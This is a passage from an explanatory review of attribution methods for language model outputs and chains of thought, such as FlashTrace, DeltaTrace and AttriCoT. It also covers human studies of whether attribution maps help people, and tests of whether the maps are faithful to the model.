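For the pencils, $\rho_0$ is 0.6, and the formula again gives 0.58 and 0.42. Further passes work the same way, but the main experiments use only one recursive step.

FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on the length of the output. For a 5,000-token output after a short prompt, it took under 20 seconds. The fastest alternative that Pan and colleagues tested took more than 38 minutes. This was Information Flow Routes, which traces contributions in a similar way but one output token at a time. The two were much closer on questions with 4,096 tokens of context, where FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and Information Flow Routes took 12.7. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, took only 2.6 seconds on those questions, but its deletion scores were much worse.

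On RISE, FlashTrace had the lowest or joint lowest score in 10 of 11 tasks that required the model to find or combine facts in a long text. Its best result was on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, where it scored 0.033 against 0.074 for Information Flow Routes. On competition mathematics, the scores were closer, at 0.348 against 0.354. On MAS, Information Flow Routes beat FlashTrace in 6 of the 11 tasks, so that method often gave tokens better proportioned scores even where it ranked them less well.

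Treating the answer and reasoning as spans also reduces accuracy somewhat. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, another set of multi-step questions, the token-by-token version had a RISE of 0.116 and took 11.2 seconds, while FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.128 and took 0.7 seconds. The researchers also warn that FlashTrace works badly when the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that it can give punctuation and connecting words more credit than their meaning justifies.

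### Are a few steps back enough?

One recursive step can miss the start of a longer chain. Suppose 0.9 of the answer's attribution goes to a line of reasoning g2 and 0.1 goes to b. Of g2's attribution, 0.9 goes to an earlier line g1 and 0.1 goes to b, and all of g1's goes to a. After one recursive step, b has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and a still has nothing, because the remaining 0.81 is on g1. A second step moves that 0.81 to a.

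In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of FlashTrace and similar methods, based on models that reason about images. In their example, the model's answer depends on an officer's cap, and the relevant patch of the picture influences the answer through several words of the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge". The patch ranked 164th out of 176 in a direct map, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and second when they added up all the paths.

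Their method, VTRACE, uses the closed form

$$R = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

in which $W$ holds the direct influences, divided by the largest of them, and $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count. Apart from the scaling, this is the same sum as in CAGE, since $A(I-A)^{-1}$ equals $(I-A)^{-1} - I$. VTRACE reduced the deletion version of RISE by 18% on average over six sets of visual questions. That gain also includes two corrections for the way attribution methods underrate images relative to text, so it doesn't measure the value of the extra paths alone. The cap example isn't quite a test of FlashTrace either, because FlashTrace limits the number of steps but gives weight to all the reasoning tokens at each step, not just those on the strongest path.

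For text, Pan and colleagues tested the number of steps directly on MorehopQA.

| Recursive steps | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper says that the first step significantly improves faithfulness, but its table shows almost no effect. FlashTrace's lead over Information Flow Routes on this dataset (0.146 and 0.228) must therefore come mostly from how it handles the span. Indirect paths can still matter, as the CAGE results show. But CAGE helped most when the underlying method masked sentences, and much less when it used attention and gradients, so how much the paths add seems to depend on what the direct scores already contain.

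### Scores that add up to a measured change

The scores from CAGE and FlashTrace are shares of credit. They can't be negative, and they don't measure how much less likely the response would be without a given part of the prompt. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that addresses both limitations.

DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with a copy that replaces each token to be explained with an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the log-probability of the response, including its reasoning, among the prompt's tokens. Because the token scores are additive, a reader can sum them for a name, a sentence or a passage. If three sentences score 3, 1.5 and −0.5, masking them all lowers the log-probability by 4, which makes the response about 55 times less likely. The negative score means the third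 sentence lowered the response's probability.

DeltaTrace replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs, and it takes one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients takes many. The earlier function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but its slope between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying this slope by the input change of 2 again gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

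When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, the method has to divide the result between them. In attention, both the weights and the values they multiply can differ between the runs. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 1 to 3, so that their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity:

$$\underbrace{0.4 \times 2}_{\text{change in weight}} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.4}_{\text{change in value}} = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$$

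The total is exact, but splitting it equally is a convention, like the choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It improved most over FlashTrace on tasks that require reasoning, where RISE fell from 0.349 to 0.232 on competition mathematics and from 0.128 to 0.070 on MorehopQA. On a sample of 16 examples, it took about as long as FlashTrace (11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2) and used slightly less memory.

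The exceptions are the multi-query tasks, in which the model must find several numbers hidden in a long text. "Evidence recovered" is the share of the relevant tokens that a method ranks in its top tenth. Each cell gives FlashTrace's result first and DeltaTrace's second.

| Numbers to look up | RISE | MAS | Evidence recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 / 0.072 | 0.163 / 0.118 | 46% / 67% |
| 4 | 0.113 / 0.145 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 40% / 47% |
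| 8 | 0.352 / 0.429 | 0.427 / 0.605 | 8% / 14% |

DeltaTrace finds more of the planted sentences in every row, but masking the tokens it ranks highest does less damage to the response, possibly because its scores divide up the effect of masking everything at once, while the early steps of a deletion test mask only a few tokens. The pattern was similar on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that replaces some of its attention with a running memory that needs less computation. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12, though its RISE was again worse on all three multi-query tasks.

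The deletion test suits DeltaTrace better than FlashTrace, by Nguyen's rule that a test should measure the score a map explains. The test measures the log-probability of the full response and ends with every eligible token masked, which is exactly the change that DeltaTrace divides up. FlashTrace explains only the answer, and gives weight to the reasoning only as far as the answer depends on it. The evidence-recovery figures don't have this problem.

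These figures also change the earlier comparison between FlashTrace and other methods. On the variable-assignment tasks, Pan and colleagues ranked all the tokens in the prompt, while Liang and colleagues ranked only those in the passage containing the assignments. The table shows the percentage of relevant tokens in the top tenth, for three parallel chains of two assignments each and for a single chain of four.

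| Method | Three chains, whole prompt | Three chains, passage only | One chain, whole prompt | One chain, passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 14 | 81 | 25 | 70 |
| AttnLRP | 21 | 83 | 23 | 71 |
| FlashTrace | 70 | 72 | 76 | 68 |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94 | – | 71 |

FlashTrace's large lead disappears once the ranking excludes the rest of the prompt. The older methods had probably found the right assignments but ranked instructions or the question above them. A reader who wants to know which part of a document an answer came from can leave out the instructions and question. FlashTrace used one recursive step in one evaluation and three in the other, but that can't explain why the other methods improved so much.

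### Which step influenced which

None of these comparisons tests the links between reasoning steps. A developer who wants to know which earlier line led to a mistake on line 30 of a solution needs a score for each pair of steps.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a method for this called AttriCoT in June 2026. It divides the prompt and the response into units, usually sentences or steps, and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it runs the model over the remaining text and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. A linear formula then estimates how much each later unit depends on each earlier one:

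$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{1}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{1}(y_\tau)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, so $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $s$ on response unit $t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of response unit $\tau$ on response unit $t$.

One run shows the effect of a removal on everything that follows, so the number of runs grows only with the number of units. A question of 5 sentences with 40 units of response takes 45 removals, and these fill in all

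$$5 \times 40 + \frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 980$$

scores. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its internal workings. Because it removes one unit at a time by default, it can miss repeated evidence, as in the museum example. A version that also removes random pairs of units did slightly better in most tests, at twice the cost.

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that removes the same units but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution. They removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measured how far the log-probability of each later unit fell. On primary-school maths problems, AttriCoT did between 3% and 19% better than the stronger version of Thought Anchors, depending on the model. Across five datasets and four models, it lost only once, narrowly, on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. The test measures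 the same log-probability that AttriCoT uses, so a small advantage over a method that measures something else isn't surprising. Asking a language model to rank the steps by importance did much worse than either method, even when that model had written the reasoning.

By these scores, the first steps depended strongly on the question and later ones less so. The question's influence then rose again, usually peaking between half and four-fifths of the way through the reasoning. Wei and colleagues think the model has reached an answer by then and is checking it against the question. The peak came later for harder problems, which is consistent with this explanation, but they haven't yet confirmed it by examining the content of the steps.

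AttriCoT's table has the same form as the one CAGE starts from, but it keeps negative scores and doesn't rescale the rows. It gives only direct influences, so a user would still have to add up the paths to learn how the prompt affected the answer through the steps.

### What a fixed response leaves out

The methods answer different questions, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

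| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| CAGE | How does the credit for this output divide among the prompt's sentences, once every written step passes its share back? |
| FlashTrace | Which prompt tokens supplied information to the answer, directly or through the reasoning it drew on? |
| DeltaTrace | How much did each prompt token raise or lower the probability of this exact response? |
| AttriCoT | How much does each later step depend on each earlier one? |

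Suppose masking the sentence about the boxes lowers the log-probability of "Maya has 36 pencils" by 4, but lowers the log-probability of the answer by only 0.3, because the model can still read the 36 in its reasoning. A direct map of the answer would show the sentence as almost irrelevant. CAGE and FlashTrace recover its importance by tracing the answer back through the reasoning. DeltaTrace recovers it by explaining the reasoning and the answer together, so the two drops add up to 4.3.

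This difference matters when the model spends, say, ten lines on an idea that it then abandons. DeltaTrace gives full credit to the parts of the prompt that led to those lines, because the lines are part of the response. CAGE and FlashTrace give those parts little credit, provided that the answer drew little on the lines. DeltaTrace is therefore the better choice for explaining why the model considered the idea at all. Explaining the answer alone requires restricting DeltaTrace's scores to the answer's tokens, which leaves out the absorbed influence again.

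All four methods keep the written response fixed, as do ContextCite and AT2. Masking the sentence about the boxes changes what the model computes as it reads "36", but it can't change the "36" itself. Without that sentence, the model would not have written "36". It might have asked how many pencils there were or invented a number, and a fixed response can't show either. A fixed response can also exaggerate the loss from masking when the model would have said the same thing in other words, as with the bridge that was "shut".

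Wei and colleagues distinguish local study, which examines one written chain, from the study of chains a model could have written. In the second kind, researchers remove or change a step, have the model write the rest again many times, and compare the answers. This takes much more computation because the model has to generate new text each time. Wei and colleagues also distinguish both kinds from the study of the model's internal reasoning, which none of these methods attempts.

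The local scores can at least narrow down what to test. If they point to the sentence about the boxes, a user can change 12 to 10 and rerun the model from the start. An answer of 15 would confirm that the model used the number. If the model still answered 18, the map would have been correct about the written reasoning but misleading about what determined the answer.

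## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation may help its reader predict what the model will write, catch its mistakes, or finish a task sooner. People may also like it. These outcomes need separate measurements because one can improve while another gets worse. For example, someone who accepts every answer without reading it finishes quickly but misses the mistakes, and people may like an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model.

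### Predicting GPT-2's next word

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive maps help people predict GPT-2's output. In the simulatability test described earlier, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 was more likely to predict next. Ten of the 20 word pairs, such as "herself" and "himself", came from the BLiMP sentences. The other ten were pairs that GPT-2 often confuses in Wikipedia text, such as "summer" and "winter" or "son" and "brother".

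The students made 4,000 judgements in total, each working through ten pairs with 40 sentences per pair. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map, chosen at random. Yin and Neubig left out gradient norm, partly because its scores are unsigned. They also balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 was right in exactly half of them, which means a student who always chose the word that really came next would score 50%.

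The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, and how often students said the map had been useful.

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Erasure | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
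| Contrastive erasure | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

The percentages are consistent with 800 judgements per row, so contrast added 13 correct answers for gradient times input and 12 for erasure. If every judgement were independent, differences of up to about 19 would be common by chance. Yin and Neubig's statistical model allows for differences between students and between word pairs, and they call the gain from contrast significant. But the p-value in their appendix is 0.050, right at the usual threshold. The appendix also attributes the gain to the sentences GPT-2 got right, while the table above shows it mainly in the sentences GPT-2 got wrong. These results are weak evidence that contrast helps people predict the model's output.

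Having a map produced a gain of between 1.7 and 4.2 points. Yin and Neubig take this as a sign that all four kinds of map help, but they report no significance test for it.

When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did no better than chance, with or without a map. This is a serious limitation, because people often consult an explanation when they suspect an error. The test sentences may be part of the problem. Without a map, students chose GPT-2's wrong word 48% of the time, so the context probably gave them little reason to prefer the right one.

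Contrast had a much clearer effect on students' opinions than on their accuracy. The share of erasure maps they called useful rose from 46.5% to 64.9%, while accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Students were also more accurate when they found the map useful (for contrastive erasure, 70.5% against 53.7% when they didn't). Yin and Neubig conclude that people can recognise useful explanations to some extent, but the link could also arise because easy sentences lead to both correct answers and favourable ratings.

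#### Does the map give the answer away?

Suppose the candidates are "barking" and "crying", and the map marks "dog" as a word that raised the output. A student can infer "barking" from general knowledge without learning anything about GPT-2. In earlier work that Yin and Neubig cite, Hase and Bansal suggested withholding certain kinds of explanation during the test because they can reveal the model's output.

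Yin and Neubig reply that this is less of a concern for attribution maps, whose design makes it hard to leak the answer in this way. They also wanted to know whether a map helps with the particular sentence it explains, which requires showing the map. The results partly support them, since scores should have been well above 66% if the maps regularly revealed the answer. But the gains were so small that they could have come from maps that only occasionally revealed it.

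The example screen in the paper also shows "Correct!" under the student's answers. The students apparently got feedback as they went, so they could have learned some patterns in GPT-2's predictions over the 40 sentences. Ten machine learning students are also a poor substitute for an editor who knows nothing about machine learning.

### Guessing a reply from a fifth of the message

Tuan and colleagues also tested words chosen at random, a control that Yin and Neubig's study lacks. In their test, people saw only the top-scored fifth of a message and picked the right reply from four. Two of the wrong replies came from other conversations and one from elsewhere in the same conversation. For each method, three workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, judged each of 200 conversations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

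| How the words were chosen | Correct reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG, Shapley-like version | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG, LIME-like version | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |
| At random | 36.15% | 3.00 |

Workers guessing among the four replies would be right 25% of the time. Seeing a random fifth of the message's words (last row) raised their accuracy to 36%, and the best version of LERG added another 20 points. LERG's choice of words therefore accounts for about 20 of the 31 points gained over guessing. Attention did no better than random selection at choosing words for this task.

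These effects are much larger than those in the GPT-2 study, but they concern a different skill. The correct reply was the one a person had written, so the workers were not predicting the model's output. A high score means the chosen words preserve the gist of the message. A program that picked keywords without using the model might preserve it just as well.

Workers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were slightly more confident with words chosen by LIME than with words chosen by Shapley values, but their accuracy was 7 percentage points lower.

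### Which displays people prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 people for their opinions of MExGen's maps. The participants worked for a large technology company and described themselves as machine learning practitioners. Each made seven comparisons between two maps of the same news article, both explaining a summary by the model DistilBart. For most comparisons, the main questions were which map better explained how the model had generated the summary and which one the participant preferred.

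One comparison was between maps based on the response's log-probability and maps based on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. The figures are percentages of participants.

| Question | Attribution method | Log-probability | BERTScore | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the summary better | C-LIME | 35.2 | 54.5 | 10.2 |
| Explains the summary better | L-SHAP | 34.1 | 60.2 | 5.7 |
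| Preferred | C-LIME | 29.5 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| Preferred | L-SHAP | 31.8 | 64.8 | 3.4 |

Participants also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP on both questions, while PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly from either. A small majority (56%) preferred maps that split the important sentences into phrases over maps that scored only whole sentences, but this could easily be due to chance.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that these results broadly agree with their automated tests, but the agreement is hard to see for the attribution methods. In the deletion test on the same model and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied, and PartitionSHAP did much worse. The participants saw a difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP, but no reliable difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP.

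This is less surprising given that participants saw only an article, a summary and some highlighting, and couldn't observe which parts of the article DistilBart had relied on. They could judge only plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words looked like a sensible source for the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures how well people think a map explains the model, not necessarily how well it does. The survey also excluded summaries with obvious errors, so it can't show which map people would find most useful for diagnosing a mistake.

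In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) compared ways of linking a response to its source. They surveyed 104 employees of a multinational technology company, in a wide range of jobs. They all saw the same question about which films Beyoncé had starred in, the same Wikipedia paragraph and the same response, about half of which was false. For example, the response swapped the years of two films and called an *Austin Powers* comedy a documentary.

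In one display, reference numbers in the response pointed to numbered sentences in the source. The other highlighted the source passages that the response had supposedly drawn on. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the system and how easy it was to judge the response's accuracy. They also ranked the displays, and the last column shows those rankings converted to a scale from 0 to 2.

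| Display | Trust | Ease of checking | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 4.29 | 0.62 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 | 1.21 |
| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 | 1.17 |

People preferred the two displays they found harder to use for checking, and trusted the system more when it used them. Some said the markings overwhelmed and distracted them. Do and colleagues recommend either display to increase trust, with a switch to turn the markings off. But the response people were checking was half false, so higher trust was a doubtful improvement.

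The survey's design makes these ratings hard to interpret. Participants always saw the plain text first and the source displays last. In between, they rated six other designs that marked how factual each part of the response was, so they already knew where the errors were, and may have been tired, when they reached the source displays. The researchers had also written the response and its markings by hand. The study didn't test whether participants could find the errors, so the "ease of checking" ratings reflect only their impressions.

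### Faster checking, but more errors accepted

A later study, *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), introduced a way of prompting a model to highlight its own chain of thought, and measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The model repeats the question with tags around the facts it selects as important, then writes its reasoning with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a number in the answer has the same colour as the number it came from in the question.

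The model wrote these highlights as part of its output, and no one measured whether the tagged facts influenced the answer, so the highlights are not attribution scores. The study is still relevant to attribution because readers of either display see coloured words in the input and have to decide whether to believe the output.

Nguyen and colleagues chose 60 right and 60 wrong responses to school-level maths problems and questions about a passage of text. They made a second copy of each response with the highlighting tags removed but the wording unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of the highlighting. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted or only plain responses. Each student judged ten responses, without notes or outside help, and had at most two minutes for each.

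| Version | Average time | Correct when the answer was right | Correct when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% ± 20.28 | 54.83% ± 30.13 |
| Plain | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% ± 28.26 | 72.21% ± 21.99 |

Highlighting cut the time by about 24%. It also led students to accept more of the answers, both right ones (84% instead of 79%) and wrong ones (45% instead of 28%). On an even mix of right and wrong answers, their accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7%.

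The figures after "±" are presumably standard deviations across students. If so, and if the groups were about equal in size, chance would typically produce differences of 6 or 7 points in either of the last two columns. The gain of 5.7 points on right answers could then easily be due to chance, while the loss of 17.4 points on wrong answers probably is not.

#### Why a better average can mislead

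Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right more often than half the time, which favours the highlights. If the model is right with probability $m$, the change in a reader's overall accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$5.66\,m - 17.38\,(1 - m)$$

This is positive only when $m$ is above about 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.3 points across five models and 17 datasets. They estimate an average loss of 2.2 points on one set of spatial puzzles, where the models were right between 47% and 72% of the time.

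Overall accuracy also counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The table applies the study's figures to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, and adds an imaginary reader who accepts every answer.

| Reader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 45 | 140 | 81.5% |
| Without highlights | 28 | 191 | 78.2% |
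| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

The reader who never checks has the best overall accuracy but catches no errors. Highlights make people somewhat more like this reader. That may be acceptable if rejecting an answer creates a lot of work and missing an error does little harm. In medicine, law and finance the reverse is often true, and Nguyen and colleagues warn about over-trust especially in these fields.

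#### Where the extra trust may come from

The two-minute limit could explain part of the effect. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted it as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Students with plain text worked more slowly, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would raise their score on wrong answers and lower it on right ones, which is the pattern in the table. How much the limit matters depends on how many judgements timed out, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report in their description of the rule.

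The wrong answers that students accepted suggest that highlighting also has a direct effect. One question asked how many field goals a kicker had made in the last quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". The highlights may have drawn readers' eyes away from the third. In another case, the model highlighted the right facts about a fog bank but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours confirmed that the numbers came from the question but couldn't show that the multiplication was wrong.

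An attribution map could also mislead in the second way, because it shows which inputs influenced an answer, not whether the calculation is correct. It is less certain that a map would mislead in the first way. A faithful map might give the third field goal a low score, which would also hide it, but a reader who knows that the colours represent influence could take the pale text as a warning that the model had overlooked something. An experiment would be needed to find out whether people read it that way.

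### What a decisive study would need

The five studies cover different parts of the problem, and none combines all the features that would settle whether attribution helps.

| Study | Scores computed from a model | Performance tested | Wrong outputs included | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Neubig | yes | yes | half | no |
| Tuan and colleagues | yes | yes | no model outputs | yes |
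| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | yes | no | no obvious errors | no |
| Do and colleagues | no | no | one, half false | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues | no | yes | half | no |

A control group with random highlights matters most for claims about speed. Colour breaks up a long text and gives readers somewhere to start, so any highlighting might save time. Earlier experiments cited by Nguyen and colleagues found that good highlighting can improve reading comprehension and inappropriate highlighting can harm it. The control group should see as many highlighted words as the other groups, in the same colours, but in random places. If it is as fast and trusting as the groups that see real attributions, the information in the attribution scores isn't responsible for their speed or trust.

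The task should also resemble what people use a map for. In the earlier example of an invented fact in a summary, the developer already knows what the model wrote and wants to know what to change. An experimenter could show participants the document, the summary and a map, and ask which of several edits to the document would remove the false statement. Running the model on each edited document would give the correct answer. This also avoids the worry about giveaways, because participants can already see the output and have to predict something the map doesn't directly show.

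A study in which people check answers should report missed errors and false alarms separately, along with the time taken. It should count judgements that time out as a separate category.

Researchers also need enough judgements to detect the effect they are looking for. To reliably detect a gain as small as the 1.6 points in Yin and Neubig's comparison of gradient maps, they would need about 14,000 judgements per condition, even if every judgement were independent. A rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors that readers catch would take only about 350 judgements of wrong answers per condition to detect, and would matter far more to the people using the maps.

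## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

An attribution map can be wrong about what drove the output even when readers find it convincing and it improves their guesses about the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, usually by changing the input and measuring the effect on the output. The results depend heavily on how they change the input.

### Why a deletion test can mislead

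In a deletion test, the probability may fall partly because the damaged text no longer resembles the complete text that language models learn from, as the first example suggested.

In that example, the prompt was "Can you stop the dog from", and deleting "dog" lowered the probability of "barking" from 0.60 to 0.15. Suppose that deleting "the" lowers it to 0.20, because "Can you stop dog from" is broken English too, so the two words look about equally important. Suppose the tester then swaps words instead of deleting them. Replacing "the" with "that" lowers the probability only to 0.58, but replacing "dog" with "baby" lowers it to 0.02, which suggests that of the two words, only "dog" mattered much.

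Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered text becomes abnormal. They altered the highest-scored 10% to 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews. They counted a result as abnormal if the model, an off-the-shelf version of Gemma-2b, assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of abnormal texts for four attribution methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling.

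| What happened to the tokens | Gradient norm | Erasure | Gradient × input | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 83.8 | 81.4 |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 94.8 | 93.3 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewritten by a 1.4-billion-parameter model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Rewritten by a 6-billion-parameter model | 8.3 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

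The first row shows that deletion produced abnormal text four times as often for gradient times input as for gradient norm. This makes the methods harder to compare, because a difference between their deletion scores may partly reflect how badly the deletions damage the sentence.

The altered texts rarely registered as abnormal for a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned to classify these reviews. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models handle damaged input better. But a sentence full of mask markers is abnormal, so the low figures may only mean that the fine-tuned model no longer distinguishes it from normal text.

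### Editing the text until the answer changes

Their alternative test keeps the text fluent. It uses a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill gaps in a text so that the result suits a given label. The test has four steps:

1. An attribution method ranks the words by how much they favour the predicted label over the runner-up.
2. A program masks the top 10%.
3. The editor fills the gaps with words meant to produce the runner-up label.
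4. If the prediction doesn't change, the program masks another 10% and tries again, up to a limit of 50%.

The most faithful map is the one that needs the fewest token changes to flip a text's label. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts per dataset, averaged here across three editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news topics | Off-the-shelf: short reviews | Off-the-shelf: long reviews | Off-the-shelf: news topics |
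|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

When the model was fine-tuned, gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random scores on reviews. With one editor, gradient norm changed the label of 67.5% of the short reviews, compared with 22.5% for random scores. On the off-the-shelf model, which is closer to the general-purpose models people use to generate text, their advantage shrinks to a few points, and on news topics no method reliably beats random choice.

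The inventors of Integrated Gradients recommend 20 to 300 steps along its path, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five, which may partly explain its poor results. For this method and KernelSHAP, they also scaled the maps for the two labels to the same length before subtracting one from the other. If two words score 4 and 2 for the predicted label and 2 and 1 for the runner-up, this scaling makes the two maps identical, so the contrastive scores are zero.

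The three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, whereas deletion, masking and hiding gave rankings that agreed poorly for the off-the-shelf model. The editors' agreement is encouraging, but editors trained in the same way could share a bias. An edit also adds evidence as well as removing it. Replacing "dog" with "baby", for example, removes the dog but makes "crying" more likely. The test therefore shows where a change of wording can alter the answer, which is slightly different from showing which words produced it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor might exploit a shortcut in the model, and that they tested only classification.

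### Fluent replacements that compute the scores

*ReAGent* uses fluent replacement to produce the attribution scores in the first place. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed the method for text generators whose internal workings are hidden, so it needs only the probabilities of the next token. It starts with random scores and repeats three steps:

1. Choose 30% of the input tokens at random.
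2. Replace them with tokens that fit the context, as predicted by another language model, RoBERTa.
3. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the target's probability. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\ln\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$ and lower all the others by the same amount.

Suppose a prompt mentions a flight to Japan and the target is "Tokyo". If a round that replaces "Japan" lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.6 to 0.2, the score of each replaced token rises by $\ln(1.4/0.6)$, or about 0.85, and the scores of the rest fall by the same amount. Words that don't affect the prediction also gain if they are replaced in that round, but they lose in later rounds when "Japan" is replaced and they are not. The process stops when the model still ranks the target among its top three predictions without the lowest-scored 70% of tokens.

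Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, using two measures. Soft sufficiency uses each token's score as its chance of being kept and checks how little the model's predictions change. Soft comprehensiveness uses the score as the token's chance of being removed and checks how much the predictions change. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons by task or by model, though LIME and Integrated Gradients beat it on some pairs of task and model.

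These measures remove information by setting numbers in the tokens' embeddings to zero, which is no more natural than deleting words, so the original problem returns. An experiment in the appendix suggests that this matters. When Zhao and Shan replaced tokens with random ones instead of RoBERTa's suggestions, the process took thousands of rounds instead of a few hundred, but the resulting scores did better on soft comprehensiveness for all six models (for example, 8.2 against 5.1 on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2). Fluent replacement may not make attribution more faithful, or a test that damages the text may favour scores that came from damaged text. In the second case, the results are weak evidence about ordinary input.

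### Controlling how much of the text remains

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) identifies another flaw in the soft measures. A token's score sets its chance of being kept, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, because the model had more text to work with.

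The correction raises every score in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of being kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

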